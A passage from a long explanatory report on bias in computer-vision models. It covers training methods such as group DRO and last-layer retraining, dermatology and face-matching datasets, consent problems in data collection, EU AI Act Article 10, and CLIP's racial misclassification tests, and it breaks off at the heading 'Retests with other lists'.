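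Neither method adds any information about B, and a heavy weight makes the model depend more on the accidents of a small sample. Asiaee and Aryan show that full reweighting is therefore not the best choice when data is limited. Suppose the training data in their medical example contains 1,000 patients, 100 of them from the minority, which makes up 30% of the patients the model will serve. Their formula for the variance is proportional to λ²/100 + (1 − λ)²/900, where λ is the minority's weight. With λ at 30%, the result is as noisy as training on about 690 equally weighted patients. With λ at 25%, it is as noisy as training on 800. The best weight lies between the two shares:

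λ = (1 − γ) × share among users + γ × share in the training data

The number γ is between 0 and 1. It is larger when the minority sample is small or the groups are alike, and it approaches zero as the data grows.

Researchers often test such methods on two collections of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used in this way. One is CelebA, the celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. They make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The other is Waterbirds, which the team made by pasting photos of birds onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the birds appear in front of their usual habitat:

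| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model can get most of these pictures right by looking only at the background, and it then fails on waterbirds on land.

Discarding pictures works surprisingly well on both collections, because most of the discarded pictures had led the model to learn the shortcut. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds and 5,548 in CelebA, which removes more than 95% of the data. In results compiled by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 89.1% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 85.6% on CelebA.

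### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

choose the model that minimises max over g of (average loss on group g)

If one model has error rates of 2% on group A and 20% on group B, and another has 1% and 35%, the first is better by the standard of group DRO, but the second is better by the standard of ordinary training on a mix of 95% A and 5% B. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high, so pictures from that group change the model more. Sagawa and colleagues found that this added less than 5% to the training time.

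Group DRO worked poorly at first because a large network can memorise its whole training set. The network tested labelled practically every training picture correctly, including the 56 of waterbirds on land. The loss was then close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce, even though memorising those 56 pictures had not taught the network to recognise new ones.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, solved this. The team penalised large weights, the numbers a network adjusts during training, and made the penalty 10,000 times as strong as usual for Waterbirds and 1,000 times as strong for CelebA. The table shows accuracy on new pictures from the group with the lowest accuracy.

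| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual penalty | 60.0% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 76.9% | 41.1% |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% |

Under the strong penalty, a network cannot classify every training picture correctly, so the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. Standard training did poorly on the rarest groups, and its accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds fell to 35.7% even on the training pictures. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5%. Stopping training early, before the network had memorised the training pictures, had a similar effect to the penalty.

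Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses, so that training would give small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

They then tuned each method separately and compared the results:

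| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Equal sampling, which is much simpler than group DRO, gave most of the benefit on images. On a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from standard training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

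On Waterbirds, group DRO improved results for small groups but raised the overall error from 3.0% to 6.5%. The overall error weights each group by its share of the training data, where waterbirds on land make up about 1% of the pictures. Standard training is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects the same mix in use and minds every mistake equally.

### Retraining only the last layer

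Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn to recognise the birds and still misclassify them because its last layer gives the background too much weight. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the usual way and then tested them on the same kind of birds against plain grey. Accuracy on the worst group was 73.8% with the backgrounds present and 93.7% without them. For a network trained without any birds in front of the wrong habitat, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.

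They kept the rest of the network as it was and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which all the groups were equally common. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO. Overall accuracy fell by about four points on each. Training a new last layer takes minutes on a single chip, even with more than a million pictures.

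The method depends on the network having already learned the useful features. The networks for Waterbirds and CelebA were pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied some of the bird features. In a harder artificial test, each picture showed a car or truck below a digit that always indicated the correct label. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to classify them well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, add that a network may detect a useful feature in its early layers and discard it before the last one. By using features from all the layers, they improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

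### Comparisons on more data sets

A method can do well on two popular data sets and poorly on others. To check for this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. The methods improved worst-group accuracy for some types of subpopulation shift but not for others.

Developers also have to choose among many versions of a model, and most methods rely on pictures with group labels to do so. Yang and colleagues found that simply picking the version with the highest accuracy on its worst label worked surprisingly well as a substitute. In CelebA, that means comparing each version's accuracy on blond and dark hair without knowing anyone's sex.

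Raising worst-group accuracy can lower precision. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men and about 66,700 dark-haired men. A model that classifies 90% of each group correctly labels 1,248 blond men and 6,670 dark-haired men "blond", so only 16% of its "blond" labels on men are correct. A model that classifies 50% of the blond men and 99% of the dark-haired men correctly has a precision of 51%. The first model has much higher worst-group accuracy, but the second kind would be safer for a label that is insulting when wrong, such as "gorilla".

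By 2025, still no method reliably beat standard training. Jones and Glocker report that new methods often set a record on one benchmark but do worse than standard training in broader evaluations. Some narrow the gap between groups by performing worse on the better-off group, which researchers call levelling down. Jones and Glocker argue that no method can suit every data set, because each makes an assumption about where the bias comes from. For example, some methods remove all information about group membership from a network's features. That can help if the link between group and label is an accident of the training data, but if the same link holds among users, removing it discards useful information.

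Recent work has mostly tried to reduce the need for group labels. Li and colleagues avoid using group labels with generative classifiers, which learn what the pictures for each label look like and choose the label that makes a new picture most probable. Such a model has to account for the whole picture, so it cannot rely on the background alone. With networks trained from scratch, it reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for standard training. On CelebA, it reached 69.4% on the worst group, compared with 50.5%, but its overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

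*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training pictures by how clearly the network's features favour the correct label, and looks for cues that work in both halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network and keeps the best. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method that used the same group labels. The last step still needed group labels on the pictures, and the other methods' results came from earlier papers, so the methods were not all run under the same conditions.

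All these methods depend on correct labels for the pictures used in tuning. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect dense breast tissue in X-rays and deliberately mislabelled some of the dense images from one manufacturer's machines, which supplied 89% of the data. The model still detected 89.8% of the dense cases from those machines when its threshold was set using correct labels, but only 51.8% when the labels used had the same fault.

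### Rare combinations and scarce groups

Blond men are rare in CelebA, but men make up about 42% of the pictures and blond women another 14%. The training data therefore includes plenty of men and plenty of blond hair, and a network only has to learn not to use a person's sex to predict hair colour. Waterbirds has the same structure, with more than a thousand waterbirds and thousands of land backgrounds in its training data. In both cases, reweighting the features a network has already learned can fix most of the problem.

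That may not work for people who are scarce in the training data. If a face-matching network has never learned the features that distinguish West African women, a new last layer cannot use them. If a photo app's training set held only five pictures of Black people in dim light, giving each a thousand times the weight would mostly make the network memorise them. Yang and colleagues treat scarce attributes and misleading links between attributes and labels as different types of shift, and they do not list scarce attributes among CelebA's problems. High accuracy on blond men is therefore weak evidence that group DRO would have prevented the Google Photos error.

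Some experiments have tested groups that really were scarce. *Representation Matters* varied the share of older and younger patients in the skin-lesion data and of animals and vehicles in the small photos. Group DRO reduced the errors of individual groups more than resampling did, and both methods helped most when one group was almost absent. But neither helped as much as a better mix of training data, and both made little difference when the mix was already good. On the book reviews, reweighting made the results worse.

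Kim and colleagues had more success with tables of numbers. In their simulation, when the model made a prediction for a typical minority case, it gave only 23% of its weight to examples from that case's own group. They guessed the groups by clustering similar cases, applied group DRO, and retrained 8,320 of the model's parameters, or 0.016%. The share rose to 56%, and accuracy on the worst group improved. The table that the model consults for each prediction already contained the minority groups' examples, so the retraining only had to increase their weight.

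### LeCun and Gebru on a face-sharpening model

In June 2020 a face-sharpening program called PULSE set off a public argument about whether biased data explains biased models. PULSE, developed at Duke University, takes a tiny, blocky photo of a face and searches the faces that an image generator can produce for a sharp one that looks like the original when shrunk. When someone gave it a blocky photo of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face.

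Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased. He blamed the generator's training photos, which mostly showed white people, and said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, replied that she was tired of this framing and that the harms of machine learning cannot be reduced to biased data sets. LeCun answered that he had never called data the only cause, and he named other causes, including the model's design, its training objective and how people use it.

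LeCun's explanation of this picture is plausible. A generator trained mostly on white faces will produce mostly white faces, and many different faces look the same when shrunk to a few pixels. But the program's design can also make the imbalance worse. Suppose 80% of the faces that fit a blocky photo are white, because 80% of the training photos were. With the same training data, a program that picks one of those faces at random returns a white face 80% of the time, while a program that always returns the most typical face may return a white face every time.

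The results on Waterbirds and CelebA are also evidence that the data is not the only cause, since changing only the training method cut the error on blond men from 52% to 11%. But Gebru objected to more than error rates. A face-sharpening program would invent the details of a face even if it were trained with group DRO on a larger, perfectly balanced dataset, and police who used the result to look for a suspect could end up looking for somebody who does not exist.

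### What compression does to rare groups

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in a 2021 essay that calling bias a data problem understates the responsibility of model designers, because their choices can amplify or reduce the harm done by uneven data. Changing the design may also be easier than fixing the data, since developers often cannot record every sensitive attribute of the people in their pictures.

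Hooker's main evidence came from compression, which shrinks models to fit devices such as phones. Pruning deletes the internal numbers that seem to matter least, and quantisation stores each number less precisely. For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), she and her colleagues applied one kind of pruning and two kinds of quantisation to networks that classified CelebA portraits. They compared sets of 30 models to avoid mistaking chance differences between training runs for effects of compression.

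*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, reports that pruning increased errors on underrepresented subgroups. In earlier experiments by Hooker's team, pruning did the most harm to certain categories, typically those with fewer training examples, while quantisation affected individual categories much less. A likely reason for pruning's uneven effect is that a network handles common cases with a few general rules and rare ones with many small adjustments, which pruning removes first.

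This damage is easy to miss in an average. If pruning leaves the error on group A at 2% and raises the error on group B from 20% to 30%, the overall error in a mix of 95% group A and 5% group B rises only from 2.9% to 3.4%. A developer might accept that half-point increase to get a model that runs on a cheap phone.

Hooker's evidence partly supports both sides of the Twitter argument. The training data was the same before and after pruning, so the extra errors came from a design choice, the pruning itself. But those errors affected groups with few examples, so a better balance of pictures would probably have protected them.

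More recent results for language models are less consistent. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measures separately for male and female subjects how often a model prefers a stereotyped answer. After one kind of quantisation, that preference rose by about 6 percentage points for men and fell by about 4 for women, while the overall figure hardly changed. Which subgroup changed most depended on the model and the test. These results do not contradict Hooker's findings, because they concern stereotyping rather than error rates, and neither men nor women are a scarce group. But a developer who has tested a model group by group cannot assume the results hold for a compressed copy.

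## Collecting more representative images, from 2019

When the training pictures contain too little information about a group for a better training method to help, the developer has to collect more pictures of that group. In one skin cancer experiment, training on a few hundred varied pictures closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. In other experiments, equal numbers of pictures from each group did not produce equal accuracy. Some collectors also obtained pictures of faces without proper consent.

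### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Most skin cancer classifiers were trained on pictures of light-skinned patients. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, to test such classifiers on other people. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so the researchers knew which were cancerous. As far as possible, they matched each dark-skinned patient with a light-skinned patient of the same sex, a similar age and the same diagnosis. Photo quality did not differ significantly between the two groups.

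The table shows how well three classifiers told cancerous lesions from harmless ones. Each score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random cancerous lesion above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new pictures, in this case the Stanford ones. The team could not fine-tune ModelDerm because it had no access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

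| Classifier | Its own test set | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, fine-tuned | Dark skin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Before fine-tuning, DeepDerm performed no better than chance on dark skin. At its usual threshold, it detected about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin.

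Fine-tuning closed the gap, but the pictures of dark skin may not be the only reason. It also trained the classifiers on smartphone photos, rare diseases and lesions doubtful enough to need a biopsy. HAM 10000 had previously been trained only on dermoscopic images, which are close-ups taken through a special magnifier. If these differences explained the whole improvement, scores on light skin should have risen about as much as scores on dark skin, but HAM 10000 gained 0.02 on light skin and 0.20 on dark skin. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same number of pictures, all of light skin, would be a more direct test.

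Changing the training method without adding pictures did not work. In an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) retrained DeepDerm with group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The retrained model scored 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as before, and two other methods did no better. This was a hard test for group DRO because the training data had no record of skin tone, so the team had to define the groups by image source and whether the image showed cancer.

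Adding pictures can also add wrong labels. Developers often ask dermatologists to label photographs by eye, so the team compared the majority verdict of three dermatologists with the biopsy results. The dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases the figures were 93% and 62%. A developer who added pictures labelled this way would therefore teach the classifier to miss more cancers on dark skin. Biopsies avoid this problem, but doctors rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless.

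### Skin tone or the mix of diseases

The classifiers in the table lost more accuracy between their own test sets and the light-skinned Stanford patients than between the light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. DeepDerm's accuracy fell by 0.27 from its own test set to the light-skinned patients, and by another 0.11 from those to the dark-skinned patients. So something other than skin tone caused most of the loss.

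Rare diseases accounted for part of the gap between light and dark skin. When Daneshjou and colleagues left them out in the 2021 study, all three classifiers improved, and ModelDerm no longer had a gap, scoring 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. Its training data included Asian as well as white patients, which may have helped. The other two classifiers still did worse on dark skin.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, argue that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. They took a network trained on skin cancer and tested how well its features could sort other conditions, mostly rashes and infections, into seven categories. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across categories, was 0.62 on the skin cancers and 0.21 on the new conditions, where guessing would give 0.14. On the Stanford pictures, each of four models had a gap in accuracy of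 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst of three skin-tone groups, and the worst group was not always the darkest.

Two problems weaken that comparison. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test pictures, so chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of the three groups, even if the groups did not really differ. The rash photos also came from a collection submitted by the public, so the kind of photograph changed along with the disease.

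Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. They found that their model's errors were associated with several types of skin condition, but not with patients' demographics. The model was 71% accurate on one new set of pictures. When they resampled that set to match the mix of conditions in the development data, the same model's accuracy rose to 79%.

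Skin tone still seems to matter. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pools results from several studies, puts the average disadvantage for darker skin at 0.07 on the same scale as the table. But a clinic whose dark-skinned patients mostly have eczema or ringworm needs pictures of those conditions on dark skin, and would gain little from more pictures of cancer on dark skin.

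### The racial mix in face matching

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested whether equal shares of each racial group are the best mix. They trained face-matching networks on 89 mixes of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces (the dataset's categories). Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, so only the proportions varied. The networks then had to decide whether pairs of photos showed the same person, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy for three of the mixes, in which the other groups shared the remainder equally.

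| African share of training faces | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| 30% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 80.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

Training on equal shares left an accuracy gap of nine points between Caucasian and African faces. Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the 30% mix, which had the same average accuracy and more even results. Their case for that mix is weak. With 6,000 test pairs per group, chance can easily change a group's accuracy by a point, and a mix with about 28% African faces was nearly as uneven as the equal one. Part of the improvement in evenness also came from lower accuracy on Caucasian faces. The 40% mix is better evidence, because accuracy on African faces rose by almost three points and hardly changed for the other groups.

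The results for Asian faces were stranger, because a network trained only on Asian faces matched them less accurately (71.8%) than networks trained only on Caucasian faces (76.4%) or only on African faces (75.0%) did on the same pairs. This may be because Asian faces filled more of the frame in the training pictures than in the test pictures. If so, the Asian training pictures were numerous enough but not varied enough.

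The team also compared two ways of adding 12,500 pictures of one group: five more photos of each of 2,500 people already in the training data, or ten photos each of 1,250 new people. More photos of the same people helped more in all but one of the comparisons. For matching, a network has to learn how much one person's face can vary, and ten photos may not show enough of that variation. Asking a volunteer for five more photos is also easier than finding another volunteer. But the training sets were small, and the advantage might disappear for a company that already has hundreds of photos of each person.

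### Which share to aim for

Giving each group its population share makes sense for a test set meant to estimate the overall error rate in use, but it is a poor choice for training data, where the sample-size formula supports giving a small group more than that.

Equal shares of the training pictures produce equal accuracy only if the groups are equally hard to learn. Suppose each group's error is 1% + c/√n, where n is its number of pictures, and c is 2 for group A and 3 for group B. The errors are equal when B has (3/2)², or 2.25, times as many pictures as A, so B makes up 69% of the total. Skin cancer may be an example. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* reports that a model trained and tested on skin cancers on lighter skin did better than one trained and tested on the same number of pictures of darker skin. The study used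 few pictures, but it recommends collecting more of dark skin than of light.

Oversampling stops helping once the group's own error has levelled off. A developer can find that point by training on a quarter, half and all of the group's pictures and checking whether the error is still falling. If it isn't, a better camera or more accurate labels may help more than extra pictures.

### Balanced numbers of men and women

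A dataset that is perfectly balanced on its recorded labels can still be imbalanced in other ways. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied two collections of pictures of people: COCO, which has labels for objects, and imSitu, which has labels for actions. In imSitu, women appeared cooking twice as often as men, and earlier research had found that trained models predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

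The team discarded pictures until each label occurred equally often with men and women. It then trained one program to guess the person's gender from a picture's correct labels alone, and another to guess it from the model's outputs. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Gender guessed correctly | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
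| From the correct labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| From the model's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the information about gender from the labels but much less from the models' outputs, especially in imSitu. Wang and colleagues think the models used unlabelled cues. For instance, children may appear in many pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A model that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set has as many male cooks as female ones.

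The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The program that guessed from the model's output received detailed scores, while the one that guessed from the correct labels received only a yes or no for each label, which carries less information. A model can also reveal gender through its scores without making more mistakes on women. But the small change in imSitu would be hard to explain if the label counts were the main source of the problem.

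Balancing also reduced COCO's training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's average precision fell from 58.2% to 48.2%. Training the network to hide gender from a second program worked better. It cut the excess information about gender by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

### Recording skin tone

A developer who wants more pictures of dark skin first has to record skin tone. Most researchers have used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to predict how easily patients would burn or tan during treatment with ultraviolet light. It originally covered only white skin, and the types for brown and black skin came later. As Kunwor and colleagues note, the scale measures a reaction to ultraviolet light rather than pigmentation. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of medical AI, adds that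 researchers have questioned whether the scale gives repeatable results in fairness tests.

Agreement can be very good when annotators have information about the patient. Two dermatologists labelled the Stanford pictures using notes from the clinic visit, and their labels differed from the notes in fewer than 1% of cases. Annotators who see only a photograph from the web have to guess how the person's skin would react to the sun, based on a colour that also depends on the lighting.

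The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-step scale for skin tone, which Google published in 2022. Annotators compare a person's skin with printed or on-screen shades. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested the scale in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, using 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people in varied lighting. Annotators could reliably match an expert's labels, even in difficult light, but those from different parts of the world chose systematically different steps for the same people. The researchers recommend that developers recruit annotators from several regions and collect more labels per image.

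Mistakes in recording skin tone make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model's true error rate is 5% on light skin and 15% on dark skin, and a fifth of the people in each recorded group belong in the other one. The measured error rates are then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%, so the measured gap is six points instead of ten.

### Real Tone and the return to calibration

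Some errors begin in the camera rather than in the training data. In October 2021 Google introduced Real Tone, a set of changes to the camera in its Pixel 6 phones. Google had asked photographers known for their portraits of people of colour to take thousands of pictures and criticise the results. Its engineers then adjusted exposure and colour balance, and reduced stray light, which can make dark skin look washed out.

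Photo labs once used Shirley cards to calibrate skin tones, but a phone can adjust its settings for each picture once it has found the face. If the detector misses a dark face against a bright window, the camera exposes for the window and makes the face even darker. Google therefore also trained its face detector on more varied pictures.

Real Tone could plausibly fix the loss of shadow detail that may have contributed to the Google Photos error, but only in new pictures. It is uncertain how much it helps classifiers, because the photographers judged whether portraits looked right, and a portrait can look better without being easier for a program to label.

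### Google's contractors and IBM's Flickr photos

Companies that try to fix a shortage of pictures can harm the people they want to include. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors working for Google had offered people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Google wanted the scans for the face-unlock feature of its Pixel 4 phone, and said it was trying to make the feature work fairly for different skin tones. Several contractors said supervisors had told them to look for people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to hurry them past the consent form or describe the task as a game. Google suspended the work and said it would investigate.

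If the account is right, the people with darker skin took the risk and Google got the benefit, since a homeless person who accepts $5 is unlikely to buy the phone. Deception also invalidates consent, even when the person signs a form.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photos with measurements of each face, to help researchers make face recognition fairer. The photos came from Flickr, where their owners had posted them under Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse a picture. IBM did not contact the photographers or the people in the pictures. NBC News reported that March that they had not known about the collection, and that it was very hard to get a photo removed. In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM under a state law that requires written consent before a company collects face measurements.

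A Creative Commons licence determines who may copy a picture. The photographer grants it, and the person in the picture may not know about it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, finds that computer-vision researchers often treat such licences as covering consent and ethics as well. It also describes a collection whose makers said it would contain only celebrities, but which included people who were not celebrities and simply had to maintain an online presence. The makers later withdrew it. IBM offered to remove photos on request, but *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) objects that people can give informed consent only beforehand.

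The argument for using such photos is that developers may never test for fairness without them. *FHIBE*, an article by researchers behind a later dataset, describes developers as having to choose between using public collections of doubtful origin and not testing for bias at all.

### Sony's consent-based dataset

In November 2025, Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a project led by Alice Xiang. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes it as the first public image dataset of people that is both consent-based and globally diverse. According to Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, it has 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in everyday surroundings with many cameras. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that the participants came from 81 countries or regions and received detailed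 information about the project and its risks before they agreed. Sony paid them, as ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* (2025) notes, and they can withdraw their pictures later.

Participants also reported their own ancestry, which removes some of the guesswork in judging race from a photograph. They chose from a list of regions and could select more than one, according to the supplement to the Nature paper *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025).

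Using the dataset, Sony found that some models were less accurate for people whose pronouns are "she/her", and traced part of this to their more varied hairstyles. Buolamwini and Gebru had suspected something similar in 2018, but their portraits lacked such detailed annotations. Asking people about themselves is useful in practice because a developer who knows that hairstyles are the problem can collect images of more hairstyles instead of simply more images of women.

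FHIBE is small even for a test set, with an average of about 24 people per country. If a model makes no mistakes on 50 people from a group, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 6%. IBM's collection had about a hundred times as many pictures as FHIBE. The researchers found FHIBE difficult and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia, so it is better evidence that companies can test for bias using images collected with consent than that they can train large models on such images.

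### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the AI Act will require representative data for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's intended purpose. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and take account of where and in what circumstances it will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data.

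Article 10 sets no minimum number of pictures and does not require equal shares. This is sensible, given the experiments on face matching, but it leaves the meaning of "sufficiently" open to dispute. The reference to intended purpose matters for skin disease, because a developer who sells a classifier to clinics that mainly treat rashes could hardly meet the requirement with pictures of cancer, however varied the patients' skin tones.

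Developers need to know people's ethnicity to check for bias, but privacy law restricts the use of such data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, allows developers to process it when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. They have to protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The permission now extends to developers of systems that are not high-risk, which would probably include photo-labelling apps like Google Photos, but it does not oblige them to run any checks.

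The same amendments delayed Article 10, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force could therefore keep using an older face-search program until that date, whatever faces its developer trained it on.

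## Models trained on web-scale images, from 2021

In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the web and their accompanying text. Training on that many pictures should have reduced the earlier errors if a shortage of examples had caused them. OpenAI's paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), calls it "a naive assumption" that such a large and varied collection will cover everything a model encounters in use. Later tests support this criticism. Models recognise more things when they train on more data, but they still do worse on rare ones, and more data can also teach them stereotypes from the captions.

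### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity between a picture and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their lists. In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of captioned pictures and adjusts both networks so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions in the batch.

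To classify a picture, a user writes sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a gorilla", and CLIP picks the one most similar to the picture. The user can change the categories by writing new sentences, without retraining the model. Researchers often multiply the similarities by 100 and convert them into probabilities with softmax, which can turn small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "gorilla" and 0.22 to "person", and these are the only labels, "gorilla" gets a probability of 95%.

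CLIP picks from a list of labels, so whoever writes the list helps determine its errors. It cannot label anyone a gorilla if the word is not on the list. Leaving the word out therefore works like label removal, except that any user can put it back. CLIP also has no "none of these" option unless the user adds one.

### OpenAI's test with animal and crime labels

OpenAI tested CLIP on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection designed to balance race, sex and age. CLIP chose from 21 labels. Fourteen combined a race with a sex, four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and three were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often CLIP chose an animal or crime label.

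| FairFace category | Animal labels | Crime labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave 4.9% of all the portraits an animal label, and did so more than two and a half times as often for Black people as for White people. However, it gave crime labels most often to White people, possibly because captions rarely mention that somebody is white. In a separate test, CLIP put only 58.3% of White people in the right race category, compared with 91.3% of everyone else, so it may have matched them less strongly to the correct label and chosen a crime label more often. CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women.

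The model often mislabeled young people, giving about 14% of those aged 20 or under an animal label and about 18% a crime label. None of the 21 labels was specifically for children, so OpenAI added "child" and ran the test again. The share of people given an animal or crime label fell from 35.0% to 4.3% among children aged 3 to 9, from 29.5% to 14.7% among those aged 10 to 19, and by one percentage point or less among people over 30. The model and its training data had not changed, so the missing label had caused most of the errors on young children. OpenAI reported this effect only by age, so it is unclear how much the extra label narrowed the gap between Black people and others.

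This is the closest published test of the 2015 Google Photos error, because it used real faces and the word "gorilla" and reported separate rates by race. It shows that a model trained on a huge number of web images could still make this kind of mistake, and did so most often with Black people. The model also gave animal labels to White people, which fits Zunger's statement about the Photos software.

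In OpenAI's test, CLIP had to assign one of 21 labels to every face, whereas Google Photos could leave a photo unlabeled. The test images were close crops of faces, unlike the concert photos that Google Photos mislabeled in 2015. OpenAI didn't vary the training data, so the test can't show whether CLIP's errors came from a shortage of Black faces in that data or from something else.

### Retests with other lists

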